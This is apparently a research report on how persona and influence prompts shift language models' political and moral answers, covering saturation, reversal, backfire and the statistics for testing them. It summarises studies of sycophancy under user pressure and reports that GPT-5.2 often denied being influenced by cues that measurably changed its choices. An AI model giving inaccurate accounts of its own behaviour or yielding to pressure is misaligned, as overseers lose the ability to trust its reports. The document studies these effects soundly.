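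The share of neutral answers also affects how much room a model has to move. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview answered neutrally 81.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6.4%. If all statements counted equally, a model with 81.6% neutral answers would have to start within 9.2 points of the centre, leaving it at least 40 points of room in either direction, whereas a model with few neutral answers could start almost anywhere.

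Two models can both start at 50, one by answering "neutral" throughout and the other by giving strong answers that cancel out. Both have 50 points of room to the left. To move all the way left, the first has to take a side on every statement, while the second has to reverse half its answers and keep the rest. If taking a side is easier for models than changing sides, the first will move further under the same persona. The dispersion scores are compatible with this, since Qwen had the second-highest and Gemini the second-lowest, but two models are too few to establish it.

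### Percentage points and log-odds

A shift of 5 points may mean something different at 50 than at 90, where most answers are already as extreme as they can be. One way to allow for this is to convert a position p, written as a fraction of the scale, to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Whether a curve flattens can depend on the unit. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. Suppose a model scores 60%, 80%, 91.4% and 96.6% as the prompts become more intense. The steps shrink from 20 to 11.4 to 5.2 percentage points, which looks like saturation, but every step adds 0.98 to the log-odds.

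The unit also affects comparisons between directions. If a model goes from 60 to 92 under a left-wing persona and from 60 to 12 under a right-wing one, the shifts are 32 and 48 points, so the rightward shift is 50% larger. In log-odds, the shifts are 2.04 and 2.40, so the rightward shift is only about 18% larger.

Converting positions to log-odds can't remove a reversal in a single model's scores on one axis, such as the fall from 93 to 90, because a higher position always has higher log-odds. Log-odds are also infinite at 0 and 100, and they magnify small random changes near those ends. They are defined for probabilities, whereas a questionnaire position is a weighted score. The conversion is most useful for checking claims about flattening, which depend on the size of each step.

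### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Bućan and colleagues also divided the variance in the scores (their average squared distance from the overall mean) among its sources. One part comes from differences between the average scores under the 13 conditions, and another from differences between the models' averages. A third part, the interaction, arises because the same persona affects different models differently. The rest is variation between repeated runs.

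| Axis | Framing | Model identity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| Society | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that framing has such a large share partly because they wrote personas to cover the whole political range. Milder personas would have produced less variation. They argue that the small share for model identity is a real finding, because models that did not move would have made it larger. That is true, but the shares add up to a fixed total, so the strong personas also shrink the model share. If every persona had moved the models half as far, the framing and interaction variances would be a quarter as large and, with everything else unchanged, the share for model identity on the economic axis would rise from 2.5% to about 9%.

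A different design can reverse the result. Bućan and colleagues cite an audit of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues, which kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, model identity explained more than 90% of the variance. The two results are compatible because each describes the variation its own design produced.

Models can respond differently even when model identity accounts for little of the variance. In the hypothetical example from the first section, Model A scored 60, 72, 84 and 90 as the prompts became more radical, and Model B scored 60, 76, 88 and 81. Their averages are almost equal, at 76.5 and 76.25. Framing accounts for 94.1% of the variance in these eight scores, model identity for about 0.01% and the interaction between them for 5.9%. Only Model B's score falls under the radical prompt, and that difference appears almost entirely in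 the interaction.

If every model retreated by the same amount, the average score under the radical persona would fall, and the retreat would count as framing. The interaction captures differences in whether models retreat and by how much. It also includes differences unrelated to reversal, such as one model moving twice as far as another at every level. Its size therefore can't show how many models reverse. Counting them requires looking at each model's response curve.

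## Saturation, reversal and backfire

Counting the models that retreat under a radical prompt requires defining "retreat". Bućan and colleagues use the word "saturation" for both curves that flatten and curves that turn down. The difference matters because a flat curve has several ordinary explanations, most of which can't explain a downturn.

### Definitions

Target-axis movement is positive when a model moves in the direction the prompt asks for. A curve saturates if a more intense prompt produces about the same movement as a milder one. It reverses if the more intense prompt produces less movement but the model still ends up on the requested side of its baseline. A prompt backfires if the movement is negative, so the model ends up on the other side.

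One possible cause of a flat curve is a ceiling effect, in which the answers are already so close to the end of the scale that a stronger prompt can't move them much further.

In these invented examples, four models start at 60 on the economic axis and the prompts ask them to move towards 100.

| Curve | Mild | Strong | Radical | What happens at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 74 | 82 | 82 | No change, with 18 points of room left |
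| Ceiling effect | 86 | 99 | 100 | Almost no change, because almost no room is left |
| Reversal | 74 | 86 | 79 | Falls 7 points, but stays 19 above the baseline |
| Backfire | 74 | 80 | 53 | Ends 7 points below the baseline |

The first two curves look alike at the last step. One way to tell them apart is to add statements extreme enough that the model doesn't strongly agree with them under the strong prompt. If its score on those statements rises under the radical prompt, the original scale was too short.

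Backfire, unlike saturation and reversal, can show up in an experiment with a baseline and a single prompt.

Whether a prompt asks for more or less of a trait also depends on where the model starts. In the personality experiment by Chittem and colleagues, asking models to be "mildly warm" made them less warm. This was not a backfire, because the models were already warmer than the prompt requested.

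### How a curve can flatten without resistance

A curve can flatten even when every increase in intensity has the same underlying effect. Suppose a model has an even chance of agreeing with a left-wing statement, and each more intense prompt adds 2 to the log-odds of agreement. With log-odds of L, the probability of agreeing is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

As L rises from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. Each step multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but the gains in probability shrink from 38 percentage points to 10 and then 1.6. The example shows a gradual ceiling effect without any resistance to the prompt.

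Bayes' rule gives a theoretical reason to expect effects to add up in log-odds. New evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models by treating the contents of a prompt as evidence about which persona the model should produce.

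In one study, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answered as someone with a particular trait or belief, such as narcissism or moral nihilism. They measured the probability that the model would answer a new yes-or-no question in the same way. As the number of exchanges increased, this probability rose slowly at first, then quickly around 50%, and then levelled off. A formula based on adding log-odds predicted the probabilities in settings it had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98.

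The same arithmetic produces this S-shaped curve when L starts lower. If L starts at −4 and rises by 2 each time, the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. An experiment with only three levels of intensity might measure the steep part of this curve or the flat part, depending on the model's baseline.

Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples, not how extreme the persona was. Their results therefore support the arithmetic for accumulating evidence, but are less informative about a change from reformist to revolutionary doctrine. They also found that each additional example had less effect than the one before, which flattens a curve further.

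A questionnaire score can level off below the end of the scale if the model's answers to some statements don't change with the prompt. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, with 100 as the left-wing end. If answers to statements with 80% of the weight move all the way to 100 while the rest stay at the midpoint, the score will level off at 90, however intense the prompt becomes.

Saturation alone cannot produce a downturn. The probability of a left-wing answer rises whenever its log-odds rise, so it can fall only if the more intense prompt lowers the log-odds. Similarly, the score on a whole axis can fall only if at least some answers become less left-wing. An account of reversal must therefore also explain why a more radical prompt would weaken left-wing answers that a milder one had produced.

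### The retreat under the radical leftist persona

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-5 and Grok 4.3 retreated by both measures that Bućan and colleagues used. Their displacement and economic score were both smaller under the level 3 leftist than under the level 2 leftist. Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview retreated only on the economic axis, because further movement on the society axis kept their displacement rising. In total, three of the seven models retreated by displacement and five by economic score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 didn't retreat by either measure.

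All five falls count as reversals rather than backfires because the models stayed to the left of their baselines. Whether random variation between runs could have produced some of these falls is a separate statistical question.

Bućan and colleagues reported that five of the seven models fell between levels 2 and 3, but not how many points each lost. Their averages set an upper limit. At level 3, the seven models were an average of 7.85 points from the left-wing end of the scale, or about 55 points in total. Scores can't go above 100, which is the left-wing end, so no model can have fallen by more than its distance from that end at level 3. The five falls therefore add up to at most about 55 points, an average of 11 each.

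The true average is probably much smaller than 11. It would be 11 only if all five models had scored exactly 100 at level 2, and Claude and DeepSeek had also scored exactly 100 at level 3. For comparison, the seven models' average leftward movement at level 3 was between 28 and 38 points.

A model's score can fall by the same small amount whether its answers become milder or switch sides, but switching takes far fewer statements. Under the scoring rule, a model loses 4 points if statements with 16% of the economic weight move from the strongest left-wing answer to the milder one, or if statements with only 4% move from the strongest left-wing answer to the strongest right-wing one.

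The three models that moved most across all 12 personas (Kimi, Qwen and GPT-5) all retreated on economics, while DeepSeek, which moved least, did not. The retreat therefore doesn't look like a general resistance to being steered, though seven models are too few to show that easily moved models are more likely to retreat.

### The other three directions

Bućan and colleagues describe a non-monotonic pattern only for the economic left. They don't say how many models moved less at level 3 than at level 2 under the right-wing, libertarian or authoritarian personas, so such reversals may not have occurred or may have gone unreported. The raw answers they released would show which.

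They report average displacement and proximity for those directions only at level 3. They also report that the rank correlation between models' shifts rose at each level in every direction, not just the authoritarian one. At level 3, it averaged 0.81 for the economic right, 0.73 for the economic left and 0.66 for libertarian personas. These figures can't rule out a reversal, because a rank correlation depends on which statements shift most, not on how far they shift. For the economic left, it rose even though most of the models lost ground.

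*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that four open models generally adopted right-wing users' positions less often than average, and radical right users' positions least often. The models became more receptive as conversations went on. Between the first and fifth turns, the adoption rate rose from 8.8% to 18.6% for radical right users and from 48.2% to 81.9% for left-wing users.

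This isn't quite a reversal in the sense used here. A radical user is likely to argue for a position further from the model's baseline, which makes full agreement a bigger step. A model could also reject a radical position but still move some way towards it, which an adoption rate wouldn't measure.

### What the end of the scale can explain

The economic left is the direction in which the models ended closest to the extreme, so a ceiling effect is a natural suspect.

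A ceiling can explain why the step from level 2 to level 3 brought no large gain, since so little room was left. It can't explain a fall by itself, because a model that has reached 95 or 100 can stay there. But when the expected gain is close to zero, even a weak influence in the other direction can cause a net loss.

A ceiling can also hide gains while leaving losses visible. Suppose ten statements have equal weight and the model's true positions can reach +4, but the questionnaire records any position above +2 as +2, "strongly agree". At level 2, all ten positions are at +2, so the score is 100. At level 3, eight rise to +3 and two fall to +1. The average true position rises from 2 to 2.6, but the eight gains are still recorded as +2 while the two losses are recorded as +1, so the score falls to 95.

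In this example the model has become more left-wing overall, but its score has gone down. The ceiling does not explain the two statements that fell. A mismatch between revolutionary doctrine and reformist statements could explain them, as could a guardrail that affects only some topics.

The libertarian personas would be a better test. With them, the models were on average 27 points from the end of the society axis, so the limit of the scale would be a much less plausible explanation for a fall between levels 2 and 3.

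### Cues that push models the wrong way

One example of backfire appeared earlier in this report: small models in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* moved right on economics when they were labelled left-libertarian. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) looked for backfire systematically in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They had models choose between two options with no added influence, then with a cue favouring option A, and then with a matching cue favouring option B.

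They used three sets of questions:

- In the triage task, the model chooses which of two groups to save from death. The groups contain one to ten people and differ in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality.
- BBQ is a test for social stereotypes. It describes an ambiguous situation and asks, for example, whether the older or the younger person was forgetful. Blandfort and colleagues removed the "unknown" option to force a choice.
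- DailyDilemmas presents everyday moral problems. Here the cues favour a value, such as honesty or loyalty, without naming either option.

Blandfort and colleagues tested models from the DeepSeek, GPT-5.2, Grok, Llama and Qwen families, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). The cues changed the choice rates by an average of 15.0 percentage points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the baseline without a cue changed the rates by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

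A cue backfired if it lowered the log-odds of the option it favoured. Backfires made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects on triage, 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. The DailyDilemmas figure comes from a single condition. Blandfort and colleagues attribute the low rate to the task's structure, in which the cue is less directly connected to either option.

On triage, cues that opposed the model's existing preference backfired in 26.1% of significant cases, compared with 13.1% for cues that supported it. Trying to moderate a model's preference can therefore strengthen it.

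GPT-5.2 accounts for much of the backfire. Without reasoning, 75% of its significant effects on triage and 73% on BBQ were in the wrong direction. With reasoning, the rates were 27% and 41%. DeepSeek's rates were between 0% and 3% throughout.

The rates for individual models imply 84 backfires on triage and 41 on BBQ, with GPT-5.2 producing 35 on each. (The BBQ count would make the overall rate 11.9%, slightly higher than the 10.5% that Blandfort and colleagues give in their main results.) Without GPT-5.2, the rate would be about 12% on triage and 2% on BBQ. GPT-5.2 therefore accounts for most of the backfire on BBQ, whereas on triage it also occurred often in Grok and Llama without reasoning, at 30% and 25%.

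### Two cues with the same side effect

A backfire doesn't always mean that a model did the opposite of what the cue suggested. In one triage comparison, opposite user preferences both made GPT-5.2 more likely to save the young. It chose to do so 57.2% of the time without a cue, 89.6% when the user preferred saving the young, and 69.9% when the user preferred saving the old.

The second cue backfired relative to the baseline. But the direction of the preference still had the intended effect, since the model saved the old more often when the user preferred the old (30.1%) than when the user preferred the young (10.4%). The two cues also shared a larger effect, raising the share of choices that saved the young by about 23 points on average, while the direction of the preference moved it about 10 points either way from that average.

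The shared effect may be a reaction to any extra sentence about the groups. To test for such reactions, Blandfort and colleagues replaced some cues with irrelevant statements of similar form. In GPT-5.2 without reasoning, a survey about which group people preferred to save shifted the log-odds by an average of 0.83, while a survey about which group listened to more jazz shifted them by 0.67. For most of the other models they tested this way, relevant cues had a much larger effect than irrelevant ones.

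In other cases the order really was inverted. In a small pilot on visa processing, GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave priority to applicants linked to a Christian parish 89% of the time. That rate fell to 11% when the prompt mentioned that the office had usually put such applicants first, and rose to 98% when it mentioned a history of putting applicants linked to an Islamic centre first.

Blandfort and colleagues treat a precedent as pressure to continue it, but a history of favouring one group can also be a reason to favour the other. Favouring the other group is a backfire only if the cue calls for continuing the precedent, and a statement about the past does not specify this. The political personas are not ambiguous in this way because they specify the views that the model should adopt.

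### Backfire and the strength of the cue

The results for the seven types of cue don't fit the idea that backfire happens simply because a prompt is too intense, since mild cues should then rarely cause it. The table shows how many of the significant effects were backfires.

| Type of cue | Triage | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence ("I think I heard somewhere...") | 37.5% | 21.2% |
| What a helpful and thoughtful assistant would choose | 31.4% | 14.3% |
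| Survey result | 30.9% | 1.8% |
| User's preference | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| Three examples of earlier choices | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Emotional appeal | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| Role-play as a member of the group | 5.0% | 27.8% |

Blandfort and colleagues report that weak evidence and survey cues backfired most. This is roughly right for triage, although appeals to what a good assistant would do backfired about as often as surveys. On BBQ, surveys almost never backfired. Role-play had the highest backfire rate there, at 27.8%, but this was only 5 of 18 significant effects.

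Weak evidence was the only cue with a high backfire rate on both tasks. It was also the most hedged cue, and on triage it had the smallest average effect, at 6.7 percentage points compared with 21.1 for the three examples. Backfire therefore does not simply result from high intensity. A model may treat a vague rumour as a reason for suspicion, or as a sign that someone is trying to influence it.

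However, the cues differ in kind and aren't ordered from mild to strong. The closest thing to a test of intensity is a set of ten rewordings of the user's preference in the age comparison. The original wording, which stated a preference for saving the old, raised GPT-5.2's choice of the young by 12.7 points. The increase was 7.7 points with capital letters, 12.0 with an exclamation mark, and 21.0 with typing errors. More emphatic wording didn't make the backfire worse, at least for this cue and model.

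When a cue backfired in the triage task, the models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness. Some models, for example, chose nine Nigerians over ten Americans to avoid favouring Americans. This suggests that a cue can backfire by drawing attention to a possible bias. But such reasoning is available only when models write out their steps, and backfire was most common when they didn't. In a separate analysis of DeepSeek's reasoning on BBQ, only about 5% of the individual answers that went against the cue gave discrimination or resistance to influence as the main reason.

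### Models' accounts of their own choices

Blandfort and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence their choice and whether it had worked. Another model sorted the replies. In 78% of the 5,200 replies from conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but said it had made no difference. The models almost always noticed the cue.

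The 78% mainly reflects GPT-5.2, which supplied 5,100 of the replies. In 92% of its 100 replies, DeepSeek said the cue had affected its choice. GPT-5.2 also often denied being influenced when a cue had worked as intended, in 69% of replies on triage and 21% on BBQ. On triage, its denials were therefore only slightly more common when the cue backfired (83%) than when it worked.

Many of the denials may also be true. A significant backfire means that the choice rate changed over many trials, but most of the individual choices could have been the same without the cue. In the age comparison, the preference for saving the old raised the share of choices for the young from 57.2% to 69.9%, a net change of about 13 choices in 100, so "it did not affect my choice" could be accurate for most of the others. The experiment shows that GPT-5.2's replies don't reflect a change in its overall behaviour,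 but it doesn't show that 78% of the replies were false.

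## Testing whether a response curve turns down

Five models scored less left-wing under the radical leftist persona than under the milder one. This could be an effect of radical prompts in general, a quirk of one persona text, or random variation between runs. With three levels, each curve has only two steps, and the only evidence for a downturn is the second. Each level also has only one text, so a change in intensity is always a change in wording too.

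### How often five models would fall by chance

Suppose the level 2 and level 3 personas have exactly the same effect. Random variation would then make each model's score slightly higher or slightly lower at level 3, with equal probability. If the seven models vary independently, the number of falls behaves like the number of heads in seven coin tosses. Of the 128 equally likely outcomes, 21 have five falls, 7 have six and 1 has seven:

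P(at least 5 of 7) = (21 + 7 + 1) / 128 = 29/128 = 0.23

Measured by displacement, only three models retreated:

P(at least 3 of 7) = 1 − (1 + 7 + 21) / 128 = 99/128 = 0.77

Among seven models, five or more falls would occur by chance almost one time in four, and three or more falls more than three times in four. Six or more falls would have a probability of 8/128 = 0.06, which just misses the usual 5% threshold, so only a fall in all seven models would pass it.

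The count is better evidence against a curve that keeps rising. If each model had a 70% chance of scoring higher at level 3, five or more would score lower only about 3% of the time. A flat curve, however, fits the count well.

The count is weaker evidence still because the models probably don't vary independently. They all received the same two texts, so an odd phrase that lowers one model's score will tend to lower the others' too. Suppose the random parts of the models' changes follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two models. The number of models whose scores fall is then equally likely to be anything from zero to seven. This is because each change behaves like the model's own random term minus one shared term, so a score falls when the model's own term is the smaller of the two, and the shared term is equally likely to hold any rank among the eight terms.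 The probability that at least five models fall is therefore 3/8, or 0.38, and the probability that all seven fall is 1/8.

The real correlation is unknown, and estimating it would take several pairs of texts.

### What counts as one observation

For each model, the comparison between levels 2 and 3 uses 1,400 answers (70 statements × 10 runs × 2 levels). Even a tiny difference could be statistically significant in a test that treated these answers as independent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or manipulates. Treating responses as independent experimental units is called pseudoreplication.

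The right unit depends on the claim:

| Unit | Number available | What it lets a researcher generalise to |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1,400 per model | Nothing by itself, because answers cluster by statement and text |
| Statement (item) | 70, the same at both levels | Other statements of the same kind |
| Run (replicate) | 10 per model and level | More runs of the same model with the same texts and statements |
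| Persona text | 1 per level | Other prompts of the same intensity |
| Model | 7 | Other models |

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a strict rule that counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every output drawn from them as one unit. This rule reduces 670 rows to 52 units in one of its datasets. It would leave the two leftist personas with one unit at each level, and there would be no way to estimate how much texts of the same intensity differ.

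*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) discusses a related mistake, the fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers treat a random sample as if it were the whole population. Its example is treating a single output as representative of everything a prompt might produce. Using a single text to represent a whole level of intensity raises the same problem.

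Seven models are also too few for a confident claim about models in general. Lin recommends treating comparisons among very few models as descriptions of those models, and suggests using at least 20 models for a multilevel analysis, which estimates variation between and within models together.

The unit of analysis can change the apparent shape of a curve. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of small language models, the average priming effect rose with the dose in all nine combinations of model size and training length. Yet in one combination, the effect rose consistently for only 12 of 25 items. Likewise, an average can fall if a few statements fall a long way, even when most stay the same or rise.

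Bućan and colleagues warn that formal tests of saturation are sensitive to the unit of analysis. They therefore call their counts "descriptive endpoint nonmonotonicity" and do not claim to have proved a reversal in any single model.

### Testing the last step in one model

The ten runs per level could still establish a narrower claim, that one particular model scores lower with this level 3 text than with this level 2 text. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, would work as follows:

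1. Take the model's ten economic scores at level 2 and its ten at level 3.
2. Draw ten scores at random from each set, allowing repeats, and subtract the level 2 average from the level 3 average.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.
4. If the whole interval is below zero, variation between runs is an unlikely explanation for the fall.
5. Do the same for level 3 minus the baseline. For a reversal, this interval should be above zero.

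With only ten runs per level, the interval tends to be slightly too narrow. To generalise to other statements, a researcher would resample the statements instead, keeping each statement's answers at both levels together.

A rough calculation shows how small a fall this test could detect. Bućan and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.7 points between runs on the economic axis for DeepSeek under the hardline authoritarian persona. If scores under the leftist personas vary as much, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 × √(2/10) = 2.1 points, and a 95% interval extends about 4.4 points either side. A fall of 8 points would be detectable, but a fall of 3 would not. Economic scores may well vary less under the leftist personas, since they specify economic views and the authoritarian one does not, in which case the test could detect smaller falls.

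That standard deviation comes from a temperature check. Bućan and colleagues ran the hardline authoritarian persona on DeepSeek twice more at a temperature of 0.1. The displacement was 41.2, compared with 45.8 at the usual 0.7, and the model moved in the same direction on all four axes. Large shifts evidently don't depend on a high temperature, at least in this model. But the check is weak evidence about reversal, because it covers one level of a different persona on a model that showed no retreat. The 4.6-point gap between the two temperatures could also be as large as some of the retreats.

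Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested each step of a three-level curve directly. They gave models 240 short moral stories and asked for a verdict on each. A user then asserted the opposite verdict hesitantly, fairly confidently or with certainty. They measured the effect of each assertion as the share of verdicts that changed, minus the share that changed when they deleted the assertion.

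For GPT-5 mini, the effects were 25.2, 39.8 and 21.0 percentage points. The effect rose by 14.6 points at the first step (95% interval 10.4 to 18.8) and fell by 18.8 at the second (14.4 to 22.9). Both intervals exclude zero, which is much stronger evidence of a downturn than a count of models whose scores fell.

Huang and Zhang resampled the stories, so the result should extend to similar stories. It is less clear whether it extends to other ways of expressing certainty, because each level again had only one wording. In eight of ten models, an earlier wording of the "fairly confident" line changed the effect by at most 1 point. But an earlier wording of another line, which disputed the model's answer without stating a verdict, changed the effect on Claude Sonnet 5 by 20 points.

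### Why a significant quadratic term is not enough

With more levels, researchers often fit a quadratic curve:

shift = a + bx + cx²

Researchers can fit the quadratic y = a + bx + cx², where x is prompt intensity and y is the measured output. A negative c means that the slope gets smaller as x increases. This is also true of a curve that flattens without ever falling, so researchers may be wrong if they conclude from a negative, statistically significant c alone that the curve rises and then falls.

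Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test, now known as the U-test. The slope of the quadratic at any intensity is b + 2cx. For a curve that rises and then falls, the test has three steps:

1. Test whether the slope is above zero at the lowest intensity.
2. Test whether it is below zero at the highest intensity.
3. Accept the shape only if both tests succeed. The p-value is the larger of the two.

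An equivalent test at the 5% level checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the turning point lies within the range of the data. Lind and Mehlum applied their test to 232 observations of income and inequality from 29 countries. The two coefficients had t-values of 2.77 and 2.89, but the downward slope at the highest incomes had a t-value of only 1.85 (p = 0.03). The downturn was therefore significant at the 5% level, but the evidence for it was weaker than the evidence that the coefficients differed from zero.

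The U-test still assumes that the true curve is quadratic, and with three levels this assumption can by itself make the fitted curve turn down. Suppose a model scores 70, 88 and 89 at levels 1, 2 and 3. The only quadratic through these points peaks at about level 2.6 and has a slope of −7.5 at level 3. If the scores are precise enough, the U-test will show a significant downturn even though the scores rose at both steps. With three levels, it is better to test the difference between levels 2 and 3 directly.

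Simonsohn (2017) showed in *Two-lines* that this problem is general. Under realistic conditions, the U-test can falsely detect a turn 100% of the time when the true curve is a logarithm, which always rises.

*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) gives a recent example. A study claimed that workers are most creative when they use AI a moderate amount, and its quadratic term was significant. But on the seven-point scale for AI use, 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. A steep rise in creativity among the light users forced the fitted curve to bend down among the heavy users. When Simonsohn removed the light users, the downturn disappeared. A large jump between mild and moderate prompts could distort a response curve in the same way.

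Simonsohn's alternative, the two-lines test, fits one straight line to the lower intensities and another to the higher ones. The curve turns down if the lower line has a significant positive slope and the upper line a significant negative one. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, the program fits a smooth curve, finds its highest interior point, adjusts the break between the lines from that point, and then estimates both slopes. The adjustment gives more data to whichever line has weaker evidence. The lines don't have to meet, because each only has to estimate the average slope on its side.

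Simonsohn recommends standard errors that allow the noise to differ along the curve, after a reader found a case where the test gave false positives about 20% of the time without them. This matters for political scores, which usually have less room to vary near the end of the scale. The test also needs at least two levels on each side of the break, so three levels are too few.

### Comparing a monotonic fit with a free one

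Another approach is to find the best curve that never falls and see how badly it fits. Isotonic regression finds this curve by averaging adjacent scores wherever they fall. Model B in the first section scored 60, 76, 88 and 81. With equal numbers of runs at each level, isotonic regression replaces the last two scores with their average, giving 60, 76, 84.5 and 84.5.

Isotonic regression can't show a reversal, so a plateau in the fitted curve isn't evidence against one. A reader who saw only the fitted curve for Model B would conclude that the model had saturated.

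A researcher can test the isotonic fit by comparing it with a free fit, which uses the average at each level. For Model B, forcing the curve not to fall adds 3.5² + 3.5² = 24.5 to the squared error for each run per level, or 245 with ten runs per level. The researcher then simulates many datasets from the isotonic curve with realistic noise and fits both curves to each. If the extra error rarely reaches 245 in these simulations, a curve that never falls explains the data poorly.

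If intensity is a continuous rating rather than a few levels, the unrestricted fit can be a flexible smooth curve. *A Unifying Framework for Testing Shape Restrictions* (2021) uses this kind of fit and bases its test on the largest gap between the unrestricted and restricted fits. A small dip at the highest intensities will be hard to detect with any of these methods.

A curve shape that appears in a small dataset can also disappear in a larger one. In the pilot data for *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of interacting models, harmful effects appeared to jump once the amount of alignment passed a threshold. In the larger dataset, which covered 16 languages, a line with a bend fitted no better than a straight one.

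### Many tests and unstable services

The 12 personas and seven models give 28 response curves. If all of them were flat between levels 2 and 3, one-sided tests at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false reversals on average. Testing only the economic left doesn't solve this problem if the researchers chose that direction because its scores fell.

The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest of the 28 p-values with 0.05/28, or about 0.002, the next with 0.05/27, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Lin recommends choosing a small set of main tests in advance and using Holm for those, and using Benjamini–Hochberg for a wider but still limited search.

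In the experiment by Blandfort and colleagues, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing reduced the share of initially neutral BBQ conditions with unequal responses to opposite cues from 39.3% to 28.6%. Such corrections do not help if researchers pick their main tests after seeing the data, as Huang and Zhang acknowledge they did with their nine headline tests.

Commercial models can also change during an experiment. When Huang and Zhang resent identical prompts to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the effect of one line was 29 percentage points lower (95% interval 12 to 45). They collected that model's data again. When they repeated prompts a month later, only 2 of 41 comparisons showed a detectable change. Such large changes may be rare, but one could easily create or hide a reversal.

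A bootstrap over runs would not detect such a change if all level 2 runs came before it and all level 3 runs came after. Researchers can guard against this by sending prompts of different levels in random order and repeating some runs on another day. Setting the temperature to zero is not enough because, as Lin notes, small numerical differences and unannounced updates can still change the answers.

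### A design that could establish a reversal

A better experiment on the economic left would use at least five levels of intensity and several texts at each. For example, eight writers working independently could each write one persona per level, for 40 texts in total. They would keep length and tone constant and make only the economic position more extreme. Comparing levels within each writer's set would remove much of the effect of personal style. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can set intensity more finely, as in *Persona Dosing* (2026), but commercial models generally require written prompts.

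People who know neither the intended levels nor the models' answers would then rate each text for extremity, vehemence and certainty. Their ratings would show whether the levels are in the right order and whether the tone became angrier by accident. Each text's average extremity rating would also replace its level number as x, so the analysis would not assume that the levels are evenly spaced.

Another group of people would answer the questionnaire in the role of each persona. If their scores also fall at the most radical level, the drop in a model's scores may be accurate role-play.

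With three runs per text and ten baseline runs, each model would complete the 70 statements 130 times. Seven models would give 63,700 answers, as many as Bućan and colleagues collected, although their data cover four directions and these would cover one.

More texts are worth more than more runs of the same text. With k texts per level and r runs of each, the standard error of a level's average is

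SE = √(s²ₜ / k + s²ᵣ / (k × r))

where sₜ is the standard deviation between texts and sᵣ the standard deviation between runs. Suppose sₜ is 5 points and sᵣ is 4.7. One text with ten runs has a standard error of 5.2 points, while eight texts with three runs each have one of 2.0. With a single text, no number of runs can bring the standard error below 5.

Even then, a fall of a few points could go undetected. If the differences between texts don't cancel within each writer's set, a 95% interval for the difference between two levels would be about ±6 points. Using 24 texts per level and running each once would reduce the margin to about ±4 points with the same number of answers, but someone would have to write 120 personas.

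In the main comparison, the last level would score below the highest of the other four 80% of the time, even if all five had the same effect. Researchers should therefore specify in advance which two levels they will compare, or use half of the writers' texts to find the peak and the other half to test for a fall after it.

Finally, the models would answer a second questionnaire, such as the Political Compass Test. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used 11 paraphrases of each of the test's statements, and doing the same here would also reduce the influence of any one wording. If a model's score fell only on the original questionnaire, that questionnaire's statements would be the likely cause. If it fell on both questionnaires for most writers' texts, while the people playing the same personas kept moving left, the reversal would be genuine.

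## Effects of stronger certainty, pressure and evidence

The political personas become more extreme in doctrine, wording and certainty together. Other experiments keep the user's position fixed and change how certain the user sounds, how hard the user pushes, how good the evidence is, or how many people agree. If prompts generally became less effective once they were strong enough, the response curves in these experiments would turn down too. A few do, but most rise or stay roughly level.

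### Certainty

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested whether models agree more with users who sound more certain. They took 500 items from each of three datasets:

- In AITA, a Reddit user describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong.
- In LFQA, the model picks the better of two answers to a question.
- In DebateQA, the model answers "yes" or "no" to contested questions, such as whether video games make kids smarter.

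To each item they added a sentence that favoured one answer without giving a reason. It came in three strengths, such as "It might be the case", "It is probably the case" and "It is certainly the case", each with a matching negative version. Their score compares the two versions:

S = log₁₀((P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ))

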